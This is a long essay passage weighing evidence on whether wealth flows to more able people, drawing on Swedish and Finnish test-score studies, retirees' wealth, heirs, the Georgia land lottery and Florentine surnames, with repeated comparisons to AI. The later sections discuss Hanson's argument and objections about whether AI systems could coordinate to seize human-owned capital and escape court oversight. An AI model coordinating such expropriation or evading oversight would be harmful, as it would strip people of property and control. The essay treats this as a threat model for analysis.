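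Terviö also considered how much effort the young men put into the test, which Swedes took before their service began. If future top earners were especially likely to make little effort, their scores would be noisier and their average too low. There is no good reason to think this was true of Swedes but not Finns.

Both studies grouped men by pay and averaged the ability of the men at each level. That choice therefore can't explain why the two countries' results disagree, but it greatly affects what either result means. In an invented population of 10,000 men, 100 are exceptionally clever and there are 100 top jobs. If 20 of the exceptional men get top jobs, their chance of getting one is 20 percent, against 0.8 percent for everyone else. They are 25 times as likely to succeed, yet four out of five top earners are not exceptional. When Terviö instead averaged pay at each level of ability,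 Finnish earnings rose all the way up, and a little faster at the top. Even so, men in the top 1 percent of test scores had a wage in the national top 1 percent in only 11 percent of the years he observed.

### Family, luck and getting ahead early

Keuschnigg and his co-authors expected a plateau before they looked at the data. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* quotes at length their argument that rich and well-connected families help their sons into the best-paid jobs, and that early luck compounds. A man who happens to get a good first post meets better clients and gets promoted sooner, and after twenty years he may be far ahead of an equally able colleague.

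Luck can produce a plateau only if it dominates at the top. If pay were ability plus a random amount drawn from a bell curve, luck would weaken the correlation, but average ability would still rise in a straight line with pay. Oikofuge describes a model by Denrell and Liu (2012) in which luck does dominate at the top. Simulated people attempt a series of tasks, and each success makes the next one more likely. The highly skilled often succeed anyway, so an early lucky run adds little to their record. Moderately skilled people gain more from such a run, and there are so many of them that the lucky ones crowd out the highly skilled at the very top.

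Family connections could make average ability slightly lower in the top 1 percent than just below it, even if the better paid are cleverer among men without connections. To use invented numbers, suppose that 10 percent of men just below the top 1 percent owe their jobs to their families and average +0.4 in ability, while the others average +1.2. The group's mean is then 1.12. If 30 percent of men in the top 1 percent owe their jobs to their families, again averaging +0.4, and the others average +1.4, the mean is 1.10.

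This explains how a plateau could arise, but Finland and Norway also have prosperous families and lucky first jobs, and they show no plateau. Either these forces are much stronger in Sweden, which would be surprising, or something else produced the Swedish result. The University of Amsterdam (2023), where one of the authors works, named luck and social background as likely causes but cautioned that the findings might not apply to other countries or other kinds of ability.

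High pay can grow even when ability does not. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg found that wages in Swedish finance surged while the measured talent of its workers did not improve, either on average or at the top. They conclude that finance workers collect growing rents, meaning pay beyond what their skills would earn elsewhere. Someone who wants to be rich may do better by entering the right industry than by being cleverer than the people already in it.

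The cognitive tests also leave out a lot that employers pay for. The Finnish army asks conscripts 218 yes-or-no questions about traits such as self-confidence and the motivation to lead. Terviö found that average scores on this test rise with earnings much as cognitive scores do, although the correlation between the two scores is only 0.41. So a top earner with an unremarkable cognitive score may be unusually good at leading people, rather than lucky or well connected.

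### Executives, gifted children and billionaires

Chief executives are a useful check because their jobs are among the best paid and give them control over other people's capital. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) matched the Swedish army's tests of 1.3 million men with records of who ran a company. The median head of a large company was in about the top 17 percent in cognitive ability, or roughly +0.95 standard deviations, and in about the top 5 percent on a combined measure of cognitive ability, personality and height. But for every large-company chief executive, there were more than a hundred men in managerial jobs who had a better combination of these traits than the median large-company chief executive and never ran a large company.

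Other researchers start with top scorers and follow them. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later*, traced 1,650 Americans who at 13 had been in the top 1 percent for mathematical reasoning. By middle age, 2.3 percent were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university. Both figures are many times the national rate. However, the children had entered a talent search, so they probably had ambitious parents as well as high scores. A mathematics test at 13 is also a narrow measure of ability.

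Many of these people chose careers that don't lead to a fortune. Low reports that the Swedish researchers made the same point about academia, which is neither the best-paid nor the most prestigious field. A very clever person also has only one career, so most of the top jobs go to other people. Neither limit applies to AI in the same way, because a company can run thousands of copies of a capable system and assign them all to whatever work pays best.

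There are no test scores for the very richest people, so *Investigating America's Elite* (Wai, 2013) used their schooling instead. About 45 percent of American billionaires had attended a university or graduate school so selective that its typical student scores in roughly the top 1 percent. Schooling is a poor measure of any one person's intelligence. Some universities favour the children of donors and former students, which makes rich heirs look cleverer than they are. The method also misses brilliant students who went to cheap state universities.

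Taken at face value, 45 percent is much higher than the correlation of 0.24 estimated above for net worth would predict. On a bell curve of wealth, about 400 billionaires among some 240 million adults would be roughly 4.6 standard deviations above the mean. At that correlation, about 11 percent of them would be in the top 1 percent in ability, and reaching 45 percent would take a correlation of almost 0.5. This calculation deserves little weight because it relies on a bell curve so far from the mean. Still, the 45 percent figure does not suggest that ability stops mattering among the largest fortunes, though even by this generous measure more than half of the billionaires fall outside the top 1 percent.

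### Wages and income from capital

Of these studies, only Wai's concerns wealth. The others measure pay or careers, and pay is spread too evenly for any small group to receive nearly all of it. Excluding capital gains, the 1 percent with the highest incomes receive 9 percent of national income in Sweden and 20 percent in the United States, according to figures that Oikofuge quotes from the Swedish paper. Even if Sweden's top 1 percent were exactly its cleverest 1 percent, everybody else would still receive 91 percent of the income.

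Income from capital depends on what people own, so it bears more directly on whether the smartest end up owning everything. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, used the same army tests for Swedish men born between 1951 and 1975, and their incomes from 2005 to 2007. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 22 percent more labour income and about 80 percent more capital income, meaning interest, dividends and realised capital gains (0.2 and almost 0.6 in logarithms).

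The researchers describe ability as a much better predictor of capital income than of earnings. This is true in the sense that the expected difference between a clever man and an average one is far larger for capital income. But the correlation with ability need not be stronger, because capital income varies enormously, from a few kronor of interest to the proceeds from selling a company. If its logarithm had a standard deviation of 2.5, against 0.8 for earnings, the correlations would be 0.24 for capital income and 0.25 for earnings. The results in logarithms also leave out men with no capital income, although the researchers found that ability makes a man more likely to have some.

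Inheritance doesn't seem to explain the gap. Among the men whose bequests Bastani and colleagues could observe, accounting for the bequests did not change the estimates. Controlling for education cut the effect of ability on both kinds of income by about half. In comparisons between brothers, the effect was still more than twice as large for capital income as for income from work. Earlier savings didn't explain much of the gap either. Better returns seem to explain part of the rest, since abler men earned more on each krona they owned.

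## Retirees who keep their wealth as their abilities decline

Wealth in the United States has been shifting towards older people for decades, even though reasoning declines in old age. Because people still own their houses and shares as their reasoning declines, old age offers a test of whether people lose wealth as they become less able. One might expect them to, since abler Swedes earned more on each krona they owned.

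### Who holds the wealth

American households headed by someone aged 70 or over owned $55.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, about 32 percent of all household wealth, according to Federal Reserve estimates on Wealth in America, an unofficial website. In 1989, people over 70 held 19 percent (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg's *Baby Boomers Over 70 Hold More Than 30% of Wealth* (2023) reports that they made up 11 percent of the population when their share of wealth reached 30 percent. Their wealth per head was therefore about 2.7 times the national average.

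Americans over 70 do little of the country's paid work. The share of people over 65 who were in the labour force fell to 10 percent in the mid-1980s and had almost doubled by 2023. If a fifth of the roughly 60 million Americans over 65 have jobs, they make up about 12 million of some 170 million workers, or 7 percent. Those over 70 must make up a smaller share.

These wealth figures are partly projections. According to the *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, Federal Reserve economists divide national totals for each kind of asset among households using a survey that runs every three years. For quarters after the latest survey, they forecast how the totals are divided, so the 2025 estimate relied on answers from 2022.

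The 2025 survey, published in October 2026, shows the same pattern. Median net worth in families headed by someone aged 75 or over was $504,900, the highest of any age group and up 37 percent since 2022 after inflation. In the group aged 65 to 74, it fell 4 percent to $431,300, according to Money Talks News' *Americans 75 and Older Saw Their Net Worth Jump 37%*. But the survey interviews different families each time, as IBTimes UK's *Americans Over 75 Pull Further Ahead in the Wealth Race* points out. Some of the rise may come from prosperous people in their early seventies moving up an age group. Richer people also live longer, which raises the median among survivors even if nobody's wealth grows.

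Most older people are not rich. Lichtenberg's *The great Boomer hoard* (2026) reports that the wealthiest tenth of baby boomer households held 71 percent of their generation's wealth in 2022, and that nearly a third of Americans over 55 had no retirement savings. Nearly 10 percent of people over 65 live below the poverty line, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S.*

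In *The Extraordinary Rise in the Wealth of Older American Households* (2025), the economist Edward Wolff attributes the long rise in older households' wealth mainly to home ownership, shares and mortgage debt. In 1989, families headed by someone over 75 owned 56 percent as much in shares as the average family. By 2022, they owned 347 percent as much. Their average net worth rose from 5 percent above the national mean in 1983 to 55 percent above it.

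Owning shares takes very little skill. Suppose a retiree has $500,000 in an index fund, which buys shares in every large company. If the fund returns 6 percent and she spends $25,000, she ends the year $5,000 richer without making any investment decisions. Lichtenberg reports that the net worth of households over 55 rose more than 20 percent in two years, thanks to a stock rally led by AI companies. Very few of those households had any part in building AI, but they gained because they already owned shares.

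### How ability changes with age

*The Age of Reason* (Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues, 2009) summarises research in which average fluid reasoning scores fall by 2 to 3 percent of a standard deviation with each year of age after 20. That adds up to between 1 and 1.5 standard deviations by the age of 70. Part of the gap arises because later generations have scored higher at the same age. Psychologists who retest the same people over decades usually find that the decline starts later, often around 60. Their studies may understate the decline, though, because people get better at a test with practice and those in poor health drop out.

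Knowledge lasts much longer than mental speed. Hartshorne and Germine (2015), in *When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?*, compared people of different ages on many tasks. Speed on a simple coding task peaked at around 18 or 19, while vocabulary peaked in the sixties or later.

Managing money uses both. Agarwal and colleagues examined ten kinds of credit transaction and found that people made the fewest costly mistakes at about 53. In one of their tests, a credit card company offered a low interest rate on debt that customers moved over from another card. But payments went towards the low-rate debt first, so new purchases kept accruing interest at the full rate. The best strategy was therefore to move the debt and then buy nothing with that card. Middle-aged people were the most likely to work this out.

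If experience improves performance by less each year while reasoning steadily declines, performance peaks when the yearly gain from experience equals the yearly loss from declining reasoning. That fits the U-shaped pattern of mistakes, but the study compared people of different ages at one time. Older people who still borrow may also be worse at managing money than those who have paid off their debts.

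Retirees' abilities vary widely, and many remain highly able. If the average 70-year-old scores 1 to 1.5 standard deviations below the average 20-year-old, and both groups are equally spread out, a randomly chosen 70-year-old would outscore a randomly chosen 20-year-old between one time in seven and one time in four. The older person would usually score higher on vocabulary.

Dementia causes a much more severe loss of ability than ordinary ageing. *Estimating the Prevalence of Dementia and Mild Cognitive Impairment in the US* (Manly et al., 2022) assessed a national sample and found that 10 percent of people over 65 had dementia and another 22 percent had mild cognitive impairment. Dementia affected about 3 percent of people in their late sixties and 35 percent of those over 90. Most retirees therefore don't have dementia, but people who have it or soon will own trillions of dollars.

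### What they lose

Money troubles often start years before a dementia diagnosis. In *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias*, Nicholas and colleagues (2021) linked the credit records of about 81,000 older Americans who lived alone to their medical claims. Six years before diagnosis, 7.7 percent of those who would later develop dementia were behind on a payment, against 7.3 percent of similar people who would not. Just after diagnosis, the figures were 7.9 and 6.9 percent. These differences are real but small, even among people with no partner to notice an unpaid bill.

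Gresenz and colleagues (2024), at Georgetown University and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported in *The Financial Consequences of Undiagnosed Memory Disorders* that in the year before diagnosis, people were about 34 percent more likely to be behind on a credit card than before the disease set in, and 17 percent more likely to be behind on a mortgage. The absolute increases are small because few older people fall behind to begin with. If 3 in 100 would normally do so, a 34 percent increase makes it about 4 in 100.

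In *Are Older People Aware of Their Cognitive Decline?*, Mazzonna and Peracchi tracked older Americans' wealth and found that people whose memory had declined severely without their noticing were more likely to lose wealth than people who knew about their decline. The losses were mostly in financial assets, among richer people who had been active in the stock market. People who don't notice their decline may keep trading when they could have handed their accounts to someone else.

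Care can cost retirees far more than their mistakes do. Genworth, an American insurer, put the median price of a private room in a nursing home at $127,750 a year in 2024. Four years there would use up the median wealth of a family headed by someone over 75. This spending is lawful and buys something the retiree needs, so it is little evidence of whether abler people can take a retiree's money.

Fraud is more relevant to that question. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $4.9 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024. Many victims never report a fraud, out of shame or because they don't realise they were defrauded. The Federal Trade Commission tried to allow for this and estimated the true loss for 2024 at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion.

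Even the highest of these figures is only 0.15 percent of the $55.3 trillion that households over 70 own. The real proportion is lower, since the fraud figures also include people in their sixties. If stocks kept rising at their recent pace, older households would make up the loss in less than a week.

The losses are much heavier for the most vulnerable. Suppose that one in eight people over 70 has dementia and that they own, on average, half as much as others their age. Together they would hold about $3.7 trillion. If they bore all $81.5 billion of the losses, they would lose about 2 percent of their wealth a year. That would be a serious drain over a decade, although many fraud victims don't have dementia.

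Relatives and friends may take more money from the elderly than strangers do. AARP, the American lobby for older people, estimated in 2023 that elder financial exploitation cost $28.3 billion a year, and that people the victims knew took $20.3 billion of it. A relative who already has the bank password doesn't need to be much cleverer than the victim to take the money.

### What protects the rest

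A retiree's wealth is safe largely because other people keep the records and enforce the rules. To steal a house, a thief needs the owner's signature or a convincing forgery, and a buyer's lawyer will check the title. People over 70 held about $12.5 trillion in U.S. real estate wealth in the third quarter of 2025, or 26 percent of the $48 trillion total, according to Redfin's *The Oldest Americans Held More Real Estate Wealth Than Ever Before*.

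Pensions protect people partly by taking decisions away from them. Social Security, the American public pension, pays monthly, and the law prevents recipients from signing away future payments, so a swindler who talks someone out of this month's money gets no claim to later payments.

Retirees can also let someone else manage their money. A woman of 65 can choose who will handle her finances if she becomes unable to, or put her savings in a trust, whose trustee must by law act in her interest. If she has made no such arrangement, a court can appoint a guardian. Some guardians steal from the people in their care. The US Government Accountability Office (2010) examined 20 cases in which guardians had improperly obtained a total of $5.4 million from 158 people. These cases were discovered because judges, auditors and relatives could follow what the guardians had done.

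Courts would find it harder to supervise an AI system than a human trustee. A human trustee may be far more capable than the person whose money she manages, but the judge who can remove her is at least as capable as she is. If an AI system managed most people's wealth and was better at finance and law than any human judge, the court would need help from other AI systems that it could trust. Without that help, a human owner might be unable to find out where their money was going, even though they still legally owned it.

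Older people are politically powerful too. About three quarters of American citizens over 65 voted in 2024, against less than half of those aged 18 to 24, according to the Census Bureau. An 85-year-old's vote counts the same regardless of her test scores. Business Report's *How retirees are driving the US economy more than ever* describes intense political pressure to protect older people and a tightening public budget.

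The government budget matters to retirees because a public pension is less secure than a house. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court held that workers have no property right in future Social Security benefits, so Congress can reduce them. When Congress raised the pension age in 1983, it spared people who had already retired. Social Security's trustees projected in 2025 that its reserves would run out in 2033, after which its income would cover 77 percent of promised benefits. Whether Congress allows that cut will show how much political power older voters have.

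### Hanson's explanation

None of this explains why the young and able don't change the rules. They run the courts, the police and the army, and they could outvote the retired. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, first gave an answer in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which imagines a future full of "uploads", software copies of human brains that work faster and for less than people do. He asked what would stop uploads from seizing everyone else's capital, and replied by asking why our children don't refuse to pay for Social Security, and why short people don't get together one night and kill all the tall ones.

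Hanson (2009), in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, applied the argument to retirees. Almost everyone could in principle agree to break the law and rob or kill some small group, but he thinks three drawbacks deter them.

1. Agreeing to do it is expensive, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile.
2. The first robbery makes the next one easier to organise. Everyone who took part then has more reason to fear being the next victim.
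3. The victims have friends, relatives and business partners among the robbers. They hear about the plan early, and they can retaliate, resist or suggest someone else to rob. Many other people would lose from their absence or think it immoral.

Hanson concludes that robots would have no more reason to exterminate us than we have to exterminate retirees, provided that the robots are well integrated into society and gain power gradually and lawfully. He says violence is more common between separate groups, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. He therefore advised against banishing uploads to remote places or treating them as property. The essay *The case for AI property rights* extends his reasoning to AI systems that own property.

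The first cost cannot be what protects American retirees, because they own so much. Dividing their $55.3 trillion equally among the roughly 300 million Americans under 70 would give each about $184,000. The younger group already owns about $392,000 a head, so the average person would end up with $576,000. If robbing the old made it more likely that someone would later take everything from her, the robbery would pay only if that added risk was below:

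184,000 ÷ 576,000 = 32 percent

This break-even risk equals the retirees' share of all wealth, however many robbers there are. Fear of being robbed next can therefore deter the average owner if she thinks the first robbery adds more than about a one-in-three chance of losing everything later. Most people own far less than the average, so they have less to lose. Someone with $20,000 would end up with $204,000 and would come out ahead unless the added risk was above 90 percent.

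The calculation overstates what a majority would gain by seizing retirees' wealth, because that wealth would lose value as people took it. Nobody would pay today's prices for shares or houses that might be seized next year, and people would save and invest less. But fear of losing their own property next seems unlikely to be the only thing that stops voters, since tens of millions of them own almost nothing that anybody could take.

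### Objections from age, votes and love

Critics of Hanson's comparison argue that the young also leave the old alone because nearly all of them expect to grow old. A 30-year-old who votes to take 70-year-olds' wealth helps create a rule that will apply to her in forty years. An AI system will never become a retired human, so it would not have this reason to leave retirees alone.

This objection is strong, but people also protect groups they never expect to join. Rich countries support people who have been severely disabled from birth, though no healthy adult will ever be one of them. Integration, however, has sometimes given people very little protection. German Jews were among the most integrated Jewish communities in Europe, and many had married non-Jews. In the 1930s the state still forced them to give up their businesses, homes and savings, and many of their neighbours and competitors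 bought the property cheaply. Hanson claims only that integration gives robbers more to lose, but in this case it was not nearly enough to deter them.

The German example also weakens the argument from fear. Robbers have less reason to worry about being next if everyone can see a clear distinction between them and their victims and expects it to last, and the distinction between humans and software is about as clear as any.

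Votes protect people from AI even better than they protect retirees from the young, because AI systems cannot vote. But governments listen to voters partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If machines filled all these roles, elections might no longer give people much power over whoever controlled the machines.

People also love their parents, and anyone who robbed them would often be taking money they would later inherit. An AI system might care about people if its developers managed to train it to, but then that training would protect us, and the costs Hanson describes would hardly be needed.

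So the difficulty of coordinating is the part of his explanation that needs the fewest extra assumptions about what AI systems want. AI systems may also find coordinating much easier than people do. Millions of people can't plan a robbery without arguments and leaks, while many copies of one AI system might reach the same conclusion separately and hardly need to discuss it. Systems owned by rival companies would find this harder, and they might have good reason to fear one another.

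Old people have also lost savings that nobody was trying to take. When the Russian government freed most prices in January 1992, consumer prices rose about 26-fold within the year. Pensioners who had put money in the state savings bank for decades lost nearly all of it, even though younger Russians loved their parents and expected to grow old too. People who owned their flats still had them. The kind of asset a person owns can therefore matter as much as whether anyone wants to take it.

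### When the old handed over the farm

European peasants had no index funds to live on, and their farms produced food only if somebody ploughed them. A couple too weak to plough had to hire help if they could afford it, give the farm to someone stronger, or go hungry. Many gave it up under a maintenance contract, which entitled them to food and housing for life. The new holder was often a son or daughter but could be an unrelated neighbour.

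George Homans, in *English Villagers of the Thirteenth Century* (1941), quotes a 1294 retirement contract from Cranfield in Bedfordshire. A father handed his land to his son, who promised to provide him and his wife with suitable food and drink in the house. If the two couples could not live together peacefully, the son had to find his parents a separate house and give them a fixed quantity of grain every year.

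Parents wanted this in writing even from their own son. They may have expected him to love them but doubted that love would be enough in a year when the harvest was poor and the grandchildren were hungry. At Jüterbog in Brandenburg, a club hung at the town gate with a verse saying that anyone who gives his children his bread and then goes hungry himself should be beaten to death with the club.

Elaine Clark (1982), in *Some Aspects of Social Security in Medieval England*, describes how villagers registered these agreements in the manor court, where an old person could complain if the food didn't arrive. The court could fine the new holder or give the land back. The lord of the manor also wanted to keep the system going, because he wanted the land held by someone who could work it and pay the rent. Court records mainly cover people who made formal agreements or fell out over them, so we can't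 tell from them how often families managed without a contract or how many old people had no land to trade.

These peasants usually kept a living but gave up the farm. Modern retirees can keep the asset itself because they can own a company without being able to run it. A person who held shares in a business run by AI systems would be in much the same position as these retirees. Someone who gave up her shares for a promised income would be closer to the couple at Cranfield, and would need a court strong enough to make the AI systems, or their owners, keep paying.

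## Heirs and lottery winners

Unlike most retirees, who earned at least part of what they own, heirs and lottery winners may never have had any ability to make money. If wealth tends to move towards abler people, these owners should lose it sooner than others. Ordinary heirs are a poor test because rich parents may pass on their abilities along with their money. Adoptions and land raffles are better tests because they separate money from ability.

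### Swedish adoptees

A child of rich parents usually gets genes, upbringing and money from the same couple, while an adopted child gets genes from one couple and upbringing and money from another. In *Poor Little Rich Kids?*, Black, Devereux and colleagues (2015) used Swedish records to study 2,479 adoptees, born between 1950 and 1970, for whom they could identify both biological and both adoptive parents. About 80 percent of Swedish adoptees in those years joined their new families before their first birthday. The comparison group was 1.2 million people raised by their biological parents.

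They ranked people by net worth among others of the same age, from 0 for the poorest to 1 for the richest. They took the children's wealth from 2006, when the adoptees were 43 on average, and the parents' from 1999. At least one adoptive parent was still alive in 2006, so few of the children would have inherited yet. The researchers then estimated this equation, with adjustments for age and sex:

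child's rank = constant + b × biological parents' rank + a × adoptive parents' rank

If officials placed babies more or less at random, b reflects what happened before the adoption, mainly genes and the pregnancy, and a reflects what happened after it. The estimates were 0.11 for b and 0.27 for a. Moving a baby from adoptive parents at the 30th percentile of wealth to adoptive parents at the 80th would therefore raise the child's expected position by about 14 percentiles. The same difference between biological parents would raise it by about 5. Among people who grew up with their biological parents, the single coefficient was 0.35, close to the sum of the other two.

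Placement was not quite random, as the biological and adoptive parents' wealth ranks had a correlation of 0.075. But that is too small to matter much, and controlling for the biological parents' wealth, schooling and income barely changed the estimate for the adoptive parents.

Inheritance made the link between adoptive parents' wealth and their children's much stronger. Black and colleagues added fewer than 100 families in which both adoptive parents had died by 2006. The adoptive coefficient in these families was 0.63, against 0.23 for otherwise similar families. (Both figures leave out the richest and poorest 5 percent of parents.) Children adopted by a couple at the 90th percentile of wealth, if everything else about them is average, can expect to be near the 59th percentile before they inherit and near the 75th afterwards. Because there were so few families, the increase has a margin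 of error of almost 0.2 either way, but even the low end is a large effect.

Children's productivity explained little of the link between their wealth and that of their adoptive parents. When the researchers held the children's schooling and earnings constant, the coefficient fell only from 0.23 to 0.21. Children of richer adoptive parents even saved a smaller share of their income, perhaps because they expected gifts or an inheritance. They also held more shares and other risky assets and earned higher returns. Allowing for that lowered the coefficient to 0.17, though some of the causation may be reversed, since people with more money can take more risk. Black and colleagues suspect that parents' gifts account for much of the rest, but they had no records of gifts. A Norwegian study of Korean adoptees, which they discuss, had such records and found that gifts explained only a little. The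 link between parents' and children's wealth was also weaker in that study, at 0.08 for adoptees and 0.18 for other children.

The small biological coefficient doesn't mean that children inherit little ability. It measures the effect of having *rich* biological parents, and wealth is a poor guide to ability. Suppose that parents' and children's test scores have a correlation of 0.5 and that scores and wealth have the correlation of 0.24 estimated earlier for Americans. If ability were the only thing that parents passed on, their wealth and their children's would have a correlation of:

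0.24 × 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.03

That is less than a tenth of the 0.35 in ordinary Swedish families. The biological coefficient of 0.11 is larger, so it probably also reflects traits such as attitudes to risk.

Comparing siblings gives a similar result. From the resemblance between adopted and biological siblings, Black and colleagues estimate that shared upbringing accounts for 29 percent of the variance in wealth rank and genes for 11 percent. For years of schooling, the estimates are 22 percent for shared upbringing and 37 percent for genes. Research on twins, however, finds that shared upbringing has little effect on wealth at retirement. Twin studies assume that identical twins are raised no more alike than fraternal twins, which is doubtful, but the conflicting results are still a reason not to rely on the exact split between genes and upbringing.

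### The Georgia land lottery

Wealthy adoptive parents can teach a child how to manage money as well as give it to them, so to isolate the effect of money, we need people who got it by chance. In 1832 the state of Georgia raffled off land it was taking from the Cherokee, and nearly every eligible white man entered. Officials put about 85,000 names in one drum, and 18,309 slips for 160-acre parcels in another, with enough blanks to equal the number of names. They drew from both drums together, matching each name with a parcel or a blank. A winner paid an $18 fee and could sell his claim without seeing the land.

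Bleakley and Ferrie (2010), in *Shocking Behavior*, searched the 1850 census for men who must have been eligible because they had a child born in Georgia in the three years before the draw. They found about 14,300 and checked the names against the printed list of winners. Before the lottery, winners and losers had been alike in nearly everything they could check. By 1850 the winners were roughly $750 richer on average, about what an unskilled labourer earned in five years. That is slightly more than the estimated value of a parcel, $464 to $716, so the average winner still had the value of his prize 18 years later.

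Many individual winners did not. The table shows wealth in land and enslaved people, the two kinds that Bleakley and Ferrie could measure for 1850.

| Position within the group | Losers' wealth | Winners' wealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25th percentile | $100 | $100 |
| Median | $800 | $1,000 |
| 75th percentile | $3,000 | $3,550 |
| Mean | $3,246 | $3,877 |

If every winner had kept a prize of average value, the 25th percentile of winners' wealth would have been several hundred dollars higher. A companion paper, *Up from Poverty?* (Bleakley and Ferrie 2012), reports that the poorest third of winners were essentially as poor as the poorest third of losers. Winners claimed their land at about the same rate at every level of later wealth, so unclaimed prizes do not by themselves explain why the poorest winners were no better off. Some parcels were worth little, and some men must have been wrongly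 matched to names on the winners' list, but neither problem is likely to explain the entire lack of a gain at the bottom.

Bleakley and Ferrie think people differ in traits that help them hold on to wealth. Some winners may have spent the money early, lacked the skill to run a farm or taken reckless risks. The study can't distinguish between these explanations or identify which winners would have been poor without the prize, so the men at the bottom in 1850 may not be the ones who started there.

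Wiley Webb, a poor, illiterate farmer who made spinning wheels and chairs to support his family, did better. He won a parcel in a separate draw for land thought to contain gold, sold it within days for $10,000, and announced that he would educate his children. Five or six years later, an acquaintance reported that Webb was educating them and had bought a good small farm and two slaves.

Most winners did not follow his example. About 34 percent of children aged 5 to 17 were at school in both winners' and losers' families. Winners could have afforded more schooling. Another Georgia farmer's accounts show fees of $2.50 to $4 a quarter for each child, so even at the higher fee, $750 would have paid for a total of more than forty years of schooling across the children. Winners' sons were no more literate than losers' sons and had no better jobs. Winners' grandchildren were no more literate than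 losers' grandchildren and, if anything, were slightly less likely to attend school.

The results for the sons' wealth are less clear. An equal split of a winner's gain among his children would have given each about $140. Bleakley and Ferrie's estimates of the sons' gain by 1870 run from minus $47 to plus $112, with standard errors of around $75. Their preferred estimate is the highest, and it is compatible with both no gain and the full $140. The sons did not turn the money into a much larger sum, but they may have received their share and kept it. Some had probably not inherited yet, since their fathers would have been about 71 on average.

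The Georgia lottery contradicts the Swedish study less than it first seems to. In both places, parents' money did little for their children's schooling. Swedish parents also had far more to pass on than the Georgia winners, whose prize raised average wealth by about a fifth and had to be divided among large families.

### When the fortune goes and the family recovers

The American Civil War produced the opposite experiment, a sudden loss of wealth. Emancipation in 1865 ended slaveholders' legal claim to other people's labour, which had been a large part of Southern wealth. Bunk's *White Americans’ Hold on Wealth Is Old, Deep, and Nearly Unshakeable* puts the loss for large slaveholding families at 38 percent at the median and 75 percent among the wealthiest.

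*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compares white Southern families who were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. Families with more slaves had lost substantially more by 1870, but by 1900 their sons had almost caught up with the sons of families who lost less, and by 1940 their grandsons had caught up completely. An earlier version of the paper found that the grandsons had overtaken their counterparts in schooling and occupation.

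These families had not lost everything, because there was very little land reform after the war and planters generally still owned their land. The census did not record wealth again in the nineteenth century after 1870, so the evidence for the sons' recovery by 1900 is less direct. Still, the families who lost more started again with less, and that made hardly any difference to their grandsons.

Ager and colleagues think that marriage and connections with other elite families may have helped the sons of former slaveholders, and that inherited skills and entrepreneurship mattered less. The sons tended to marry into other former slaveholding families. *The intergenerational effects of a large wealth shock*, an early version of the work, adds that they moved into white-collar jobs and that social networks probably gave them access to employment and credit.

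Bleakley and Ferrie reached a similar conclusion from the lottery. In Georgia, as elsewhere, rich fathers tended to have rich and educated sons, but winning the lottery did not increase sons' schooling. They infer that families pass on something other than money that leads to success. This could be ability, habits or connections, and the lottery cannot show which one matters because a random prize changes none of them. The slaveholding families provide better evidence for connections.

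Connections help only if people in good positions care who someone's family is. If AI systems made most hiring and lending decisions, a family that had lost its capital might no longer be able to use its connections to regain wealth.

### Florence after six centuries

In *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, Barone and Mocetti (2021) looked for advantages that had lasted much longer. They matched people living in Florence in 1427 with taxpayers of 2011 who had the same surnames. The elasticity between the two groups' earnings was about 0.04, so someone whose supposed ancestors earned ten times as much as another person's would now earn about 10 percent more. The link for real wealth, such as houses and land, was stronger.

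A 10 percent advantage is small, but any advantage after 584 years, or 19 to 20 generations, is surprising. If a family lost half of its advantage in each generation, only about a millionth would remain. For 0.04 of it to remain, each generation would have to pass on about 85 percent of its advantage. Barone and Mocetti suggest that people hardly changed rank before industrialisation, and that grandparents and earlier ancestors may affect a child's status independently of the parents.

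Sharing a surname doesn't prove descent, and families who left Florence or died out are missing from the modern data. Barone and Mocetti report that their results hold after accounting for the quality of the surname matches and for the missing families.

Ability alone is unlikely to explain such a long link. If parents' and children's test scores have a correlation of 0.5, almost none of an ancestor's advantage would remain after ten generations unless able people consistently married one another. That may have happened to some extent, so inherited ability can't be ruled out in Florence. But a family can pass on a house or a law practice intact. In VoxEU's *What's your (sur)name?*, Barone and Mocetti report that people today are more likely to be lawyers, bankers, doctors or pharmacists, or goldsmiths if their supposed ancestors worked in those professions.

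### Whether the wealth moves to abler people

When a fortune shrinks, someone else may get the money, but the new owner is not necessarily more able. None of these studies traces who ended up with the poorest winners' land. A clever speculator may have bought it cheaply, or a neighbour may have paid a fair price that the winner then spent.

The poorest winners are still the best evidence here that people who can't manage wealth lose it. But the traits that Bleakley and Ferrie suggest include patience and self-control, which intelligence tests don't measure. In Sweden, the estimated link between parents' wealth rank and their children's is 0.35 before most inheritances and perhaps 0.6 after them. The estimate for test scores in American data was only 0.24. The countries and methods differ, but only a large error would reverse the order.

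Georgia's winners also couldn't hold wealth as passively as today's retirees can. Bank deposits, shares and bonds were rare in the Deep South before the Civil War, so a man who wanted to keep his prize usually had to buy land or slaves and run a farm.

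## Inventors and nations: who gains from intelligence

Inventors often create wealth that other people end up owning. Richard Trevithick, a Cornish engineer, built some of the first high-pressure steam engines in about 1800. He died in poverty and lies in an unmarked grave. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out that having so many people like Trevithick nevertheless helped Britain outcompete other countries.

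Patel thinks people who worry about AI often confuse intelligence with power. Physicists, for example, don't run the world. In his view, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. An American president has it because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate. Developers train AI systems for valuable tasks such as programming, and he doubts that skill at such tasks is closely correlated with power. He expects automated firms to beat everyone else through ordinary business competition, rather than a single AI system to outthink everyone.

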